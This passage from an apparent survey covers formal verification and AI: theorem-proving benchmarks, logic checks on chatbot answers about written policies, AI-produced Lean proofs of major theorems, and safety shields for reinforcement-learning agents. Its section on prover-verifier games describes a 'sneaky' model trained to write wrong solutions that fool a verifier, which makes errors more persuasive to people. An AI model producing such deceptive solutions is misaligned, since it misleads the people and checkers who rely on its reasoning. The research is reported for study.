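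The proof tasks are now essentially solved. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Reaches State‑of‑the‑Art* (2026) reported a score of 100% in May. In October, *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) reported that EasyProver had resolved all 189 tasks "by proof or refutation". A refutation means that the benchmark's program does not meet its specification. Aristotle had earlier proved 160 tasks and refuted 23 (12% of the total), even though at least two people had reviewed each task and all the programs and specifications had passed their tests.

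*A benchmark for vericoding* (2026) tests whether models can take a formal specification and write a program with a proof that it meets the specification. The original success rate in Lean was 27%. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reran 423 of the Lean tasks with newer models. GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% in the original setup, without reasoning time or a search tool. With both, it solved 60.3% within ten calls to the model and 95.0% within 50. The rerun left out several groups of tasks, mostly because software had generated their specifications from documentation or informal code.

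Ganguly and colleagues built a harder test, AEGIS, by translating programs from the language Rust into Lean. Numbers in these programs have a maximum size, so proofs often have to show that no calculation exceeds it. One AI agent writes each specification, and a second tries to prove it. The second agent cannot change the specification, so it cannot substitute an easier statement. EasyProver proved 1,054 of 2,000 statements (52.7%) with 30 minutes for each. The rest may not all be failures, because the first agent deliberately writes some false statements.

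*CLEVER* (2025) is a benchmark of 161 problems. For each one, a model reads a description, writes a specification and proves it equivalent to a hidden reference specification, then writes a program and proves that it meets the reference. In the original tests, the best systems completed one problem. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, tested three newer systems, and the best completed 59.

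The benchmark itself caused most of the remaining failures. Sosso and colleagues found errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications, and the CLEVER team accepted every finding. In 15 cases, the reference used "and" where it needed "if … then". For example, "if the list is not empty, the result is its largest element" might become "the list is not empty and the result is its largest element", which no program can satisfy for an empty list. Two other tasks depended on unsolved mathematical problems, one of them about the Collatz sequence.

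When Sosso and colleagues accepted any reasonable reading of the description, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 151 of the 157 feasible problems (96.2%). This figure is less certain than the 59 because AI systems judged which readings were reasonable, although the researchers inspected those judgments. In 13 problems, the reference was sound but the AI's specifications followed a different, defensible reading. They differed most often on inputs at the edge of what the description covered. Descriptions of large systems probably leave more room for interpretation than these short programming exercises do.

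Writing a proof often failed to reveal a bad specification. Claude proved 34 programs correct against flawed reference specifications, and this was more common when the error made the reference weaker. CLEVER's equivalence test also treats two specifications as equivalent if exactly the same programs satisfy them, so any two specifications that no program can satisfy count as equivalent. Claude's results included two such cases. Sosso and colleagues suggest that the test also require a program that satisfies each specification.

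Scores for specifications are therefore less dependable than scores for proofs. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) examined 469 specifications that had not passed VERINA's tests. In 357 cases, the testing software itself had reported an error. In the other 112, there was not enough evidence to confirm that the specification was wrong.

### Turning written policies into logic

Companies also want to check statements against rules written in ordinary language, such as an airline's refund policy. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, described a system from Amazon that translates both the policy and a chatbot's answer into logic. They reported soundness above 99%. Amazon now sells the system as Automated Reasoning checks, and An, Bayless and colleagues give more detailed results in a later paper with the same title.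 The system works in five steps:

1. It splits the policy into passages, and a language model translates each one into variables and rules. If a rule is malformed, the model receives the error and tries again.
2. It combines the rules from all passages and merges variables that appear to mean the same thing.
3. People can review the result. They can read the rules in structured English, run test questions, and see warnings about contradictory rules.
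4. When a chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the exchange into premises and a conclusion. A solver checks whether the translations agree in meaning, even if their wording differs. By default, all three must agree.
5. The solver compares the translation with the policy and returns a verdict.

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Impossible | The premises contradict the policy |
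| Invalid | The policy and premises rule out the conclusion |
| Valid | The policy and premises imply the conclusion |
| Satisfiable | The conclusion could be true or false |

Other verdicts cover text that is ambiguous, too complex or impossible to translate. The solver checks for contradictions first, because contradictory premises would make any answer "valid".

An and colleagues illustrate this with a park that charges $50, or $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get a 40% discount but pay a $10 processing fee, and there is a 10% tax. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough, and a chatbot says no. This matches the ordinary calculation, in which $37.50 less 40% is $22.50, the fee makes it $32.50, and tax brings it to $35.75.

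But visitors can also buy park credits for 60 cents per dollar of value, which lowers the maximum discount to 25% and makes the admission fee $38.125. The visitor can pay $15 of it with credits that cost $9 and the other $23.125 in cash. With tax, the total is $35.34, so the visitor can afford it. Claude Opus 4.1 wrongly accepted the chatbot's answer, whereas the solver returned "satisfiable" and gave one scenario with credits and one without. That result was enough to withhold approval, but it is still too generous to the chatbot's answer, because the visitor had asked whether there was any way to get in, and the formal translation treated the use of credits as an unknown fact.

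### What 99% soundness measures

An and colleagues tested the system on 563 question-and-answer pairs about written policies, of which 377 were valid. They ran each pair three times, for 1,689 decisions, using policy translations that nobody had reviewed. They define soundness as

soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals / all decisions) = 1 − 10 / 1,689 = 99.4%

The denominator for soundness includes every answer the system declined to approve, so a system that approved nothing would score 100%. This system approved 179 answers, of which 10, or about one in 18, were wrong. Soundness also depends on the share of the chatbot's answers that are wrong. With the same error rates, it would be 99.8% if 10% of the answers were wrong and 99.1% if half were.

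| Method | Valid answers approved (of 1,131) | Wrong answers approved (of 558) | Soundness | Share of approvals that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 92.2% |
| Three translations, two must agree | 191 | 14 | 99.2% | 93.2% |
| Three translations, all must agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 94.4% |
| Three language models as judges, all must agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 92.4% |

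Requiring agreement removed 17 of the 27 wrong approvals but also nearly half of the correct ones. It cannot catch a misreading that all three models share, or a mistake in the translated policy. Language models used as judges approved more than twice as many valid answers, and their approvals were almost as likely to be right, so logic compares less favorably with them than the soundness figures suggest.

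The strictest setting did not approve 1,510 of the 1,689 answers (89.4%), including 962 of the 1,131 valid ones (85.1%). These figures include both answers the system judged wrong and answers it could not decide on. An and colleagues consider this acceptable because a chatbot can revise a rejected answer or pass the question to an employee. With policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. Repeated attempts could also let wrong answers through, but on the 14 test questions that the source text could not answer, the system approved only one answer after up to ten rounds, while the other methods approved between 9 and 14.

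Human review improved the system's judgments in a study of Ryanair's refund policy. Before review, the system approved 11 of 44 valid answers and 2 of 18 wrong ones. After several hours of review, it approved 20 of the valid answers and none of the wrong ones. The test was small, and the reviewers had used some of its questions while correcting the rules. Even if all 18 wrong answers had been new and independent, the true rate of wrong approvals could be as high as 15%.

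The review also showed why people have to take part. One rule denied refunds to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, while another granted refunds to anyone denied boarding. The second rule was an exception to the first, but the translation did not treat it as one. Another passage offered refunds for delays of at least five hours but did not make clear whether passengers who still took the flight would qualify. The airline has to settle that question, because a translator cannot decide what the airline's policy is.

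Other researchers have tried to check translations without a correct version to compare them with. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett translate a Texas statute into logic, back into English, and into logic again, then test whether the two formal versions are equivalent. A difference reveals a mistake, but the test misses a misreading that appears in both versions. *FOL-Proof* (2026) instead derives possible readings of a sentence from its grammar and certifies a translation only if it matches one of them. If the sentence is ambiguous, the certified reading may not be the one the writer intended. Ambiguity is common even in test data, and *NeuroSTAR* (2026) removed 48.43% of the examples in existing benchmarks because they were ambiguous or inconsistent.

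Some systems translate rules into logic but don't use the logic to check anything. In *VERAFI*, Akinfaderin and Subramanian (2025) turned accounting and securities rules into formal logic and put them in a language model's instructions. This raised accuracy on financial questions by 4.3 percentage points, to 94.7%. However, no solver checked the final answers against the rules, so the model could still break them.

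## Proofs that establish a result without explaining it

A reader can be certain that a Lean file states the right theorem and that every kernel accepts the proof, and still not understand why the theorem is true. Philosophers of mathematics distinguish proofs that explain a result from proofs that only establish it, though they disagree about what makes a proof explanatory.

### Two proofs of one formula

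De Moura's example of an AI-written Lean proof is a good test case because its theorem, that the whole numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2, can be proved in two very different ways. The AI's proof by induction shows that the formula is correct, but someone has to guess the formula first, and the proof doesn't show where it comes from.

The other proof writes the sum forwards and then backwards underneath, here for n = 5.

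| Forwards | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backwards | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If the numbers 1 to 5 are written above the same numbers in reverse, each of the five columns adds up to 6. The columns total 30, which counts every number twice, so the sum of 1 to 5 is 15. For any n, there are n columns that each add up to n + 1, so the sum of 1 to n is n(n + 1)/2.

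Mark Steiner proposed in 1978 that an explanatory proof depends on a characteristic property of something in the theorem. If you change that thing but keep the idea of the proof, you should get a new theorem. Pairing passes this test. It works because the numbers are evenly spaced, so it also works for 3, 7, 11 and 15, where four columns of 18 make 72 and the sum is 36. With the squares 1, 4, 9 and 16, the outer columns add up to 17 and the inner ones to 13, so it is easy to see why the proof fails. Induction can prove the result for squares, but only after someone supplies a new formula, n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/6. Steiner's account is difficult to apply because it is hard to decide when two proofs share the same idea.

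In the 1980s, Philip Kitcher argued that whether an argument is explanatory depends on its place in mathematics as a whole. On his view, the explanatory arguments are those that follow a small number of strict patterns and together cover as many results as possible. It is hard to say which proof of the sum this favors. Induction covers far more theorems than pairing, but its pattern is much looser and leaves most of each proof to be worked out separately.

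Johannes Hafner and Paolo Mancosu found a more serious problem in 2008. A single mechanical procedure can decide every elementary statement about the real numbers. Few methods in mathematics are more unified, yet a leading textbook author in the field avoided the procedure because its proofs did not explain anything. A universal AI prover could raise the same problem on a larger scale.

Marc Lange argued in 2009 that proofs by mathematical induction generally do not explain the results they prove. If a proof that starts at n = 1 explained why a formula holds for every positive whole number, the case n = 1 would help explain the case n = 5. But a proof can also start at n = 5 and work step by step both up and down. By the same reasoning, the case n = 5 would then help explain the case n = 1, and two facts cannot explain each other. Alan Baker replied that the version starting at 5 is needlessly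 complicated, so someone could deny that it explains the formula and still accept that ordinary induction does.

Lange later suggested that a proof explains a result when it uses a feature of the problem that resembles whatever is striking about the result. Twice the sum from 1 to n is striking because it is a simple product, n × (n + 1), and pairing shows this as n columns that each add up to n + 1. His account fits many mathematicians' reactions, but what counts as striking varies from person to person.

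Whichever account is right, Lean accepts both proofs, and nothing in its verdict distinguishes them.

### Proofs too long to survey

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that neighboring regions differ. They showed that the smallest map needing a fifth color, if one existed, would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. For each arrangement, a computer confirmed that any four-coloring of a certain smaller map could be turned into a four-coloring of the original, so no map needing a fifth color can exist. The computations took about 1,200 hours.

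Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that no mathematician could survey the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem, that is, read it through and check every step. He imagined Martian mathematicians who accept certain results because a genius called Simon vouches for them. Trusting a computer looked similar to him, and he concluded that the theorem rested partly on a kind of experiment.

In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four color theorem in Rocq, which removed any serious doubt about the programs used in the original proof. The formal proof follows a simplified version of the argument, but it still works through 633 arrangements and gives no short reason why four colors suffice.

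The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem has an even less illuminating proof. It asks whether you can color the numbers from 1 to n red or blue so that no three numbers of one color satisfy a² + b² = c², as 3, 4 and 5 do. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that this is possible up to 7,824 and impossible from 7,825 on. A single valid coloring proves the first part, but proving the second meant ruling out more than 10²³⁵⁵ colorings. The researchers divided the problem into about a million cases and ran a SAT solver on 800 processor cores for two days, producing a 200-terabyte proof. Others later confirmed the result with a formally verified checker. The proof does not explain why the limit is 7,825 and not, say, 6,000, and it does not carry over to three colors.

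William Thurston, a Fields medalist, wrote in the 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* that the controversy over the four-color theorem arose because people wanted to understand a proof as well as know the answer, and had little to do with doubts about the theorem's truth. He held that mathematicians exist to advance human understanding. He learned this as a young researcher, when he proved many theorems about foliations (ways of filling a space with layers) in terse papers that others found hard to follow. Within a few years, people were leaving the field. In his next subject, he put more effort into giving other mathematicians the background to work on it themselves.

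### Decades of reading

In August 2026, Claude formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that dozens of Claude agents worked for 11 days and produced about six billion tokens of output, and that people wrote no mathematics and no Lean except the one-line statement of the goal. An early attempt failed because the agents lost track of the project, so the successful run used a shared platform that showed which theorems depended on which. The agents usually checked that a statement was true before trying to prove it, which caught several false ones early.

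The result has 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 smaller lemmas and 13 million lines of code. Removing generated boilerplate leaves about 10.5 million lines, roughly 7% of which come from failed early attempts.

Nobody needs to read the code to learn why Fermat's Last Theorem holds, because number theorists have studied Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof since he published it in 1995. Claude followed a simplified version of that proof. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard, who was already 99.9% sure of the proof, writes that mathematicians learn "essentially nothing" new from the formalization. It matters for what it shows about machine translation of difficult mathematics. Buzzard still plans to write a guide that lets people explore the modern proof, and Anthropic agrees that formal proofs should not replace readable ones.

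The Riemann hypothesis states that all nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes how prime numbers are distributed, lie on one vertical line in the complex plane. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. It also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for a family of related functions, Dirichlet L-functions. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records that the proof was about 17 million lines of Lean and that two kernels had accepted it within a day.

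No paper accompanied the proof. Alpöge first said that a written version would exceed 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that this figure was a joke and the true one was about 60,000.

Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to shorten the proof to less than 0.5% of its original length. Rubinstein found that all six available kernels accepted the shorter version. The table is based on someone reading 1,000 lines every day.

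| Lean proof | Lines | Time to read |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat, complete | 13 million | 35.6 years |
| Fermat, without boilerplate | 10.5 million | 28.7 years |
| Riemann, original | 17 million | 46.5 years |
| Riemann, readable edition | 300,000 | 10 months |
| Riemann, compact edition | 76,000 | 2.5 months |

Most of the original length was therefore unnecessary for the mathematics. Reading 76,000 lines would still be a poor way to learn the argument, because Lean code presents routine calculations and decisive ideas in the same way.

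### Objections from mathematicians

By then the dispute about such proofs was already public. In a September 11 declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), 25 Fields medalists accepted that AI can solve major problems but argued that a solution is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem was once a good measure of progress, they argued, because it almost always required new insights, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and eventually put into textbooks. If AI companies treat the solutions as the goal, solving a problem no longer reliably leads to this understanding. The medalists also feared for students, who learn to do research by working on problems, and warned that AI-conceived ideas will never become fully alive unless mathematicians are willing to develop them.

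Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that standards of understanding have always changed. He added that the classification of finite simple groups already exceeds what any one person can absorb, and that groups of mathematicians can interpret AI proofs together. The comparison is only partly fair, because different specialists had worked out the different parts of the classification, while perhaps nobody had understood large parts of the Riemann proof when Alpöge released it.

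Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, objects to the Lean check itself. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Friedman describes a proof as a dialogue between a prover and a skeptic who gives way only when forced to. Lean performs the skeptic's part mechanically, but mathematicians also learn by playing it themselves. For example, someone who tries to picture a straight line crossing a circle at three points will fail and become convinced that two is the maximum. A person who only reads Lean's result misses this experience, so Friedman calls accepting the result basically an appeal to authority. Friedman believes theorems verified in Lean but does not claim to know them before studying the proofs.

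This case resembles Tymoczko's Simon, except that the Martians could not check Simon's claims, whereas anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the Riemann proof with kernels written by different people. Mathematicians also routinely rely on authority. Granville (2023), in *Proof in the Time of Machines*, observes that researchers build on a library of published results that they assume, and hope, are correct. Friedman's argument is therefore a weak reason to doubt a theorem that has passed the checks, but a better reason to deny that passing them gives anyone understanding.

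sunshowers (2026), in *When science communicators spread misinformation*, treats this separation of validity from understanding as the whole purpose of a formal system. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, consider it a dead end. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis had argued that a theorem earns belief through a social process in which people read, criticize and generalize it. They now describe the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October as industrial pollution, because human attention is limited and the flood will exhaust it. The numbers support part of their complaint. According to Friedman, OpenAI's models needed an average of three hours per result, and some of the manuscripts are 170 to 200 pages long. But their argument runs together belief in a theorem and absorption of its ideas. A formal check can do a good deal for the first even if nobody has attempted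 the second.

### Ideas recovered from AI proofs

Mathematicians have already extracted ideas from some AI proofs. At the end of July 2026, OpenAI circulated a proof that non-sofic groups exist. (A group is sofic if rearrangements of finite sets can imitate any finite part of its multiplication table as closely as desired.) In *On the existence of non-sofic groups*, Thom (2026) recalls recognizing that a crucial step used a theorem Thom had proved with Gábor Kun in 2019. Thom describes the step as a clever use of the theorem and says the step needed no new techniques. Within days, Thom had explained the proof's main ideas on a public mathematics forum, and Thom and Kun then wrote another paper applying them.

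Thom was unusually well placed to do this because OpenAI had released a written paper whose decisive step applied Thom's own work. In this case, a human exposition needed to add little.

Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, examined OpenAI's October release more systematically, searching 38 of its 372 problem families, mostly famous ones, for reusable devices such as new lemmas and constructions. An AI system read each family separately, usually picked out up to three devices, searched for precedents and graded the devices' novelty. One recurring pattern was proving that something exists without constructing it. For instance, one proof shows that two n × n matrices can in principle be multiplied in roughly n²·²⁵ steps, but gives no method for doing so.

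The most promising find concerned circuits built from AND and OR gates. The AI-written paper proved a lower bound on the size of such circuits with three layers. Xie combined one of its lemmas with established techniques to get a lower bound for every fixed number of layers from three up. Steiner regarded this kind of variation as a sign of an explanatory proof.

Xie's catalogue still needs a lot of checking. AI did the first readings, the novelty grades are provisional, and Xie did not compile any of the Lean code. Three of the release's papers that had no Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error, as Xena notes. Xie points out that a lemma can still be correct when the proof around it fails, but someone has to verify it separately. Xie also found no new theory on the scale of the great twentieth-century ones.

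Work on the Riemann proof shows how far exposition can get in two weeks. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three stages:

1. Number theory supplies an upper bound on certain sums over prime numbers. It holds throughout certain long ranges, and such ranges occur arbitrarily far out.
2. A zero to the right of the critical line would affect these sums in a way that the bound rules out, so no such zero exists.
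3. The zeta function is symmetric about the line, so there are no zeros to the left of it either.

The second and third stages use fairly standard methods, and the difficulty is in the first. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, derives the Riemann hypothesis from the main inequality, but reduces that inequality to 13 further hypotheses without fully proving any of them. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a shorter derivation and states that it does not derive the arithmetic bound. By early December, these accounts explained why the bound implies the hypothesis, but none gave a complete argument for the bound.

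*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Terence Tao took three AI-assisted results announced on the same day and ranked them by how "digested" they were. A readable proof about fluids came first and the Riemann proof last. Such a ranking is more informative than a division into understood and not understood, because a proof can move up as it becomes better understood.

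### Training models to write checkable solutions

Developers can also train models to write solutions that are easier to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with grade-school math problems. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model wrote the solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly, and in the sneaky role for wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. After each round, the researchers retrained the verifier to catch the latest misleading solutions.

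As training went on, people with little time became better at judging the helpful solutions, although they had taken no part in the training. They became worse at judging the sneaky ones, so the method also produced more persuasive errors. Training for legibility also limited accuracy, and the helpful model gained only about half as much as a model trained purely to get the right answer. The solutions from that second model, however, became harder for people to check.

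A later paper, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), tries to avoid this drawback by using two models. One learns only to solve problems, and the other learns to rewrite the solutions in a checkable form while keeping the answers. Mathematicians and AI systems are similarly simplifying the existing Riemann proof.

AI models that are good at mathematics do not automatically write readable proofs. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who worked with Alpöge and several AI models on equations for frictionless fluids, called the first AI-written proof Alpöge sent "the most horrendous I have ever read", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

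Even successful legibility training would solve only part of the problem. Kirchner and colleagues rewarded solutions that a reader could check, and the inductive proof of the sum formula is very easy to check. To get the pairing proof instead, developers would need to reward explanation, and the philosophical accounts do not yet define explanation precisely enough to score it.

### When a certificate is enough

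A chip manufacturer usually needs a proof that its design is correct, but not an explanation of why. A circuit that multiplies two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and testing a billion of them per second would take about 10²² years. Everyone agrees on the specification, which is ordinary multiplication, so a checked proof that the circuit meets it is enough. Design errors can be expensive. In 1994, a few missing entries in a table made Intel's Pentium chip divide some numbers wrongly, and replacing the chips cost the company $475 million. If engineers change the design, they can run the proof search again without understanding the old proof.

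Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* gives the example of Amazon, which uses solvers about a billion times a day in the security controls for its cloud storage service without anyone writing out the proofs for people to read. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) recommends a similar division of labor for overseeing AI, in which a person checks the short, readable end of an argument and a formal system checks the long, mechanical end. This works if everything the person cares about is at the readable end.

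*Automation and Validation* (2025) recommends formal proofs mainly where errors could be catastrophic, as in systems that prevent aircraft collisions, because the proofs take a lot of work. AI has since made them much easier to produce.

A certificate can be enough within mathematics too. In 1976, Gary Miller devised a fast test for prime numbers whose correctness depended on the generalized Riemann hypothesis. If the hypothesis holds, the test can determine whether a number n is prime by running a simple calculation for each whole number up to 2(ln n)², which is about 950,000 when n has 300 digits. Anyone who uses the test needs the hypothesis to be true but doesn't need to know why it is. The same goes for the many other theorems that mathematicians have proved by assuming the hypothesis.

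Someone who wants to extend the Riemann proof to other functions has to know which steps depend on special properties of the functions it already covers, and which would still work without them. Knowing that the kernels accepted the proof does not help with that, and the written accounts are least complete at the arithmetic bound, where the answer is likely to matter most.

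## Rules enforced while a system acts

Unlike a prover whose proof is rejected, an agent acting in the world may not get to try again, so each action has to be checked before it is taken. In reinforcement learning, a shield does this by blocking or replacing any action that could break a formal safety rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) shows how to build shields for learning agents.

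### How to build a shield

One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 liters. The agent opens and closes the inflow valve and tries to use as little heating energy as possible. Engineers build the shield in four steps:

1. Write the safety rule. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and after every switch the valve must keep its new position for at least three seconds. In temporal logic, where G means "always", the ban on overflowing becomes G(level < 100).
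2. Model the environment. Between 1 and 2 liters flow in per second when the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 liter flows out. The model can omit heating costs, which don't affect safety, but it must include everything the water level might do.
3. Compute the states from which the agent can always stay safe.
4. In each state, allow only the actions that are certain to lead to another of these states.

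The standard method for the third step starts with every state that satisfies the rule and removes the hopeless ones in rounds:

W₀ = all states that satisfy the rule

Wₖ₊₁ = all states in Wₖ with at least one action that can lead only to states in Wₖ

The computation stops at a fixed point, when a round removes no more states, and it always reaches one if there are finitely many states. In the worst case, the tank's level rises by 2 liters per second. The table uses whole liters and shows which states the computation removes because the tank could overflow.

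| Round | Levels removed | If the valve must stay open for at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 and 99 | one more second |
| 2 | 96 and 97 | two more seconds |
| 3 | 94 and 95 | three more seconds |

A fourth round removes nothing more. The shield therefore prevents the agent from opening the valve above 93 liters, even though the tank still has room. For similar reasons, at the low end it keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 liters. The rule and the model together had 602 states, and building the shield took less than a second.

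Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield enforces the rule and interferes as little as possible. The shield blocks an action only if, in the model, that action could lead to a violation the agent could no longer prevent. Both results assume that the model covers the real environment, so the proof no longer applies if the tank springs a leak that drains 3 liters per second.

### Why a penalty is weaker

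A more common approach is to reduce the agent's reward whenever it breaks the rule. As with semantic loss, training can still sacrifice compliance with the rule for other goals. The agent also has to break the rule to learn about it.

In a driving simulation by Alshiekh and colleagues, an agent that lost points for hitting walls was still crashing at the end of training, while a shielded agent never crashed and learned faster. In a grid world, an unshielded agent with large penalties failed to reach the highest score. In the Atari game Seaquest, the shield prevented all violations without changing the agent's performance. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result from a world with slippery ground and lava, where an unshielded agent earned a reasonable reward but broke the safety rule throughout training.

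A shield does not necessarily teach the agent to be safe. If the shield replaces an unsafe action with a safe one and the agent receives the reward for the safe one, the agent has no reason to stop proposing the unsafe action. Training can penalize such proposals, but this does not guarantee that they disappear. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore keep this kind of shield in place after training.

### A braking distance that depends on a sensor

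Suppose a vehicle travels at 10 m/s, takes 0.5 seconds to react, and then slows down by 5 m/s every second. It needs

10 × 0.5 + 10² / (2 × 5) = 5 + 10 = 15 meters

to stop. A shield can guarantee that the vehicle never hits a stationary obstacle by starting this maneuver when the obstacle is 15 meters away.

Suppose the sensor overestimates the distance by 3 meters, so an obstacle reported at 15 meters is only 12 meters away. The vehicle travels 5 meters before the brakes engage and has 7 meters left to brake. It hits the obstacle at √(10² − 2 × 5 × 7) = √30, or about 5.5 m/s, even though the shield followed its rule exactly and the proof about the rule contains no error.

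Engineers can restore the guarantee by starting to brake at a reading of 18 meters, provided that the sensor never overestimates by more than 3 meters. They need similar limits for the other figures, such as the braking rate. On a wet road where the vehicle slows by only 4 m/s every second, it needs 17.5 meters to stop. A margin can't help if a network misses the obstacle or reports it under the wrong symbol.

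The shields in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) use uncertain sensor readings directly. They multiply the probability of each action by the probability that it is safe, then rescale the results to add up to 1. Suppose an agent is equally likely to accelerate or brake, and the readings imply that accelerating is safe with probability 0.2 and braking with probability 1. The chance of accelerating falls from 50% to 0.1 / 0.6, or about 17%. This adjustment suits training because it changes smoothly with the readings, but it still allows the dangerous action some of the time. It also depends on accurate estimates of the sensor's uncertainty.

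### Shields that allow a small risk

In many environments, every useful action carries some risk, and a shield that insists on zero risk may block nearly everything. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, instead compare each action with the safest one available. Their shield allows an action if

δ × (risk after this action) ≤ (risk after the safest action)

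where δ is a number between 0 and 1, and both risks assume that the agent makes the safest possible choices afterwards. If the safest action carries a risk of 1% and δ is 0.5, the shield allows any action with a risk of up to 2%.

One test of the shield used the arcade game Pac-Man. The risk of being caught depends on where the player and the ghosts are, but not on which dots remain, so the model could be reduced from about 10⁵⁰ states to about 10¹². With one ghost in a small maze, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. With four ghosts in a large maze, the shield took five and a half hours to compute on a single processor thread. It raised the agent's average score from −129 to 340, but the agent still won no games, because the shield looked only ten steps ahead and could not keep the ghosts from surrounding the player.

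Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the total risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three stages. (A Markov decision process, or MDP, gives the probability of each next state after each action.) In each of the first two stages, the agent can take an action with a 10% risk of disaster or one with no immediate risk. The last stage carries a 10% risk whatever the agent does.

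If the total risk must not exceed 20%, one risky action is acceptable, since it brings the total to 1 − 0.9² = 19%, but two bring it to 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%. In both stages, the risky action raises the lowest achievable risk from 10% to 19%, so Jansen's shield treats the stages alike. It allows both risky actions with δ = 0.5 and blocks both with δ = 0.6. To allow exactly one, a shield has to track what the agent did earlier.

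Even a shield with a perfect memory cannot always tell whether an agent meets a limit on total risk, because it does not see what the agent would have done in other situations. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent into one of two rooms, each with a safe action and a disastrous one, and the total risk may be at most 50%. An agent that would choose the disastrous action in only one of the rooms meets the limit, but an agent that would choose it in both has a risk of 100%.

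The shield has information only about the room the agent has entered, not about what the agent would have done in the other. If it allows the disastrous action in both rooms, it fails to enforce the limit. If it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with an agent that met the limit. Heck and colleagues use this example to prove that, for limits strictly between 0 and 1, no shield can always enforce the limit and never interfere with an acceptable agent. A zero-risk shield can do both.

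A shield can enforce a safety limit while allowing as many actions as possible. It starts with only the safest actions and adds others one at a time, after checking that the worst combination of allowed actions stays within the limit. Engineers can do this from logs or between an agent's runs. Adding actions during a run can break the safety guarantee, even if every version of the shield is safe on its own.

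The table shows results for agents trained to maximize reward without regard to safety. Each cell for a shield gives the risk of reaching a bad state, followed by the share of the agent's actions that the shield allowed. The δ-shield is a variant that limits the increase in risk instead of the ratio.

| Task and risk limit | Risk without a shield | Zero-risk shield | δ-shield | Shield built between runs |
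|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management, 5% | 47.9% | 0% / 77.1% | 47.9% / 100% | 4.7% / 83.9% |
| Drone delivery, 20% | 24.0% | 0% / 20.7% | 24.0% / 100% | 16.0% / 53.8% |
| Larger drone delivery, 20% | 91.2% | 0% / 16.0% | 13.9% / 91.5% | 19.7% / 73.3% |

The δ-shield did nothing in the first two tasks, but in the third it met the limit and allowed more actions than the guaranteed shield. Users of the δ-shield have to measure the total risk separately. The guaranteed shield needed more computation than the zero-risk shield. It handled 700 to 1,800 decisions per second, compared with 2,200 to 2,900, and used up to 432 megabytes of additional memory, compared with at most about 10.

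### When the probabilities are unknown

All these calculations use the probabilities in the model, which engineers often have to estimate from data. As with tests of fidelity, trials without an accident only put an upper limit on the risk. After ten such trials, the 95% confidence interval for the risk extends up to 31%, and after 20,000 it extends up to about 0.02%.

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) design shields for the worst-case probabilities within such intervals. They choose the intervals so that, with 95% confidence, all of them contain the true probabilities. If they do, the risk stays below the chosen limit during and after training. In their experiments, shields based on simple estimates often exceeded the limit when data were scarce, but the worst-case shields stayed within it.

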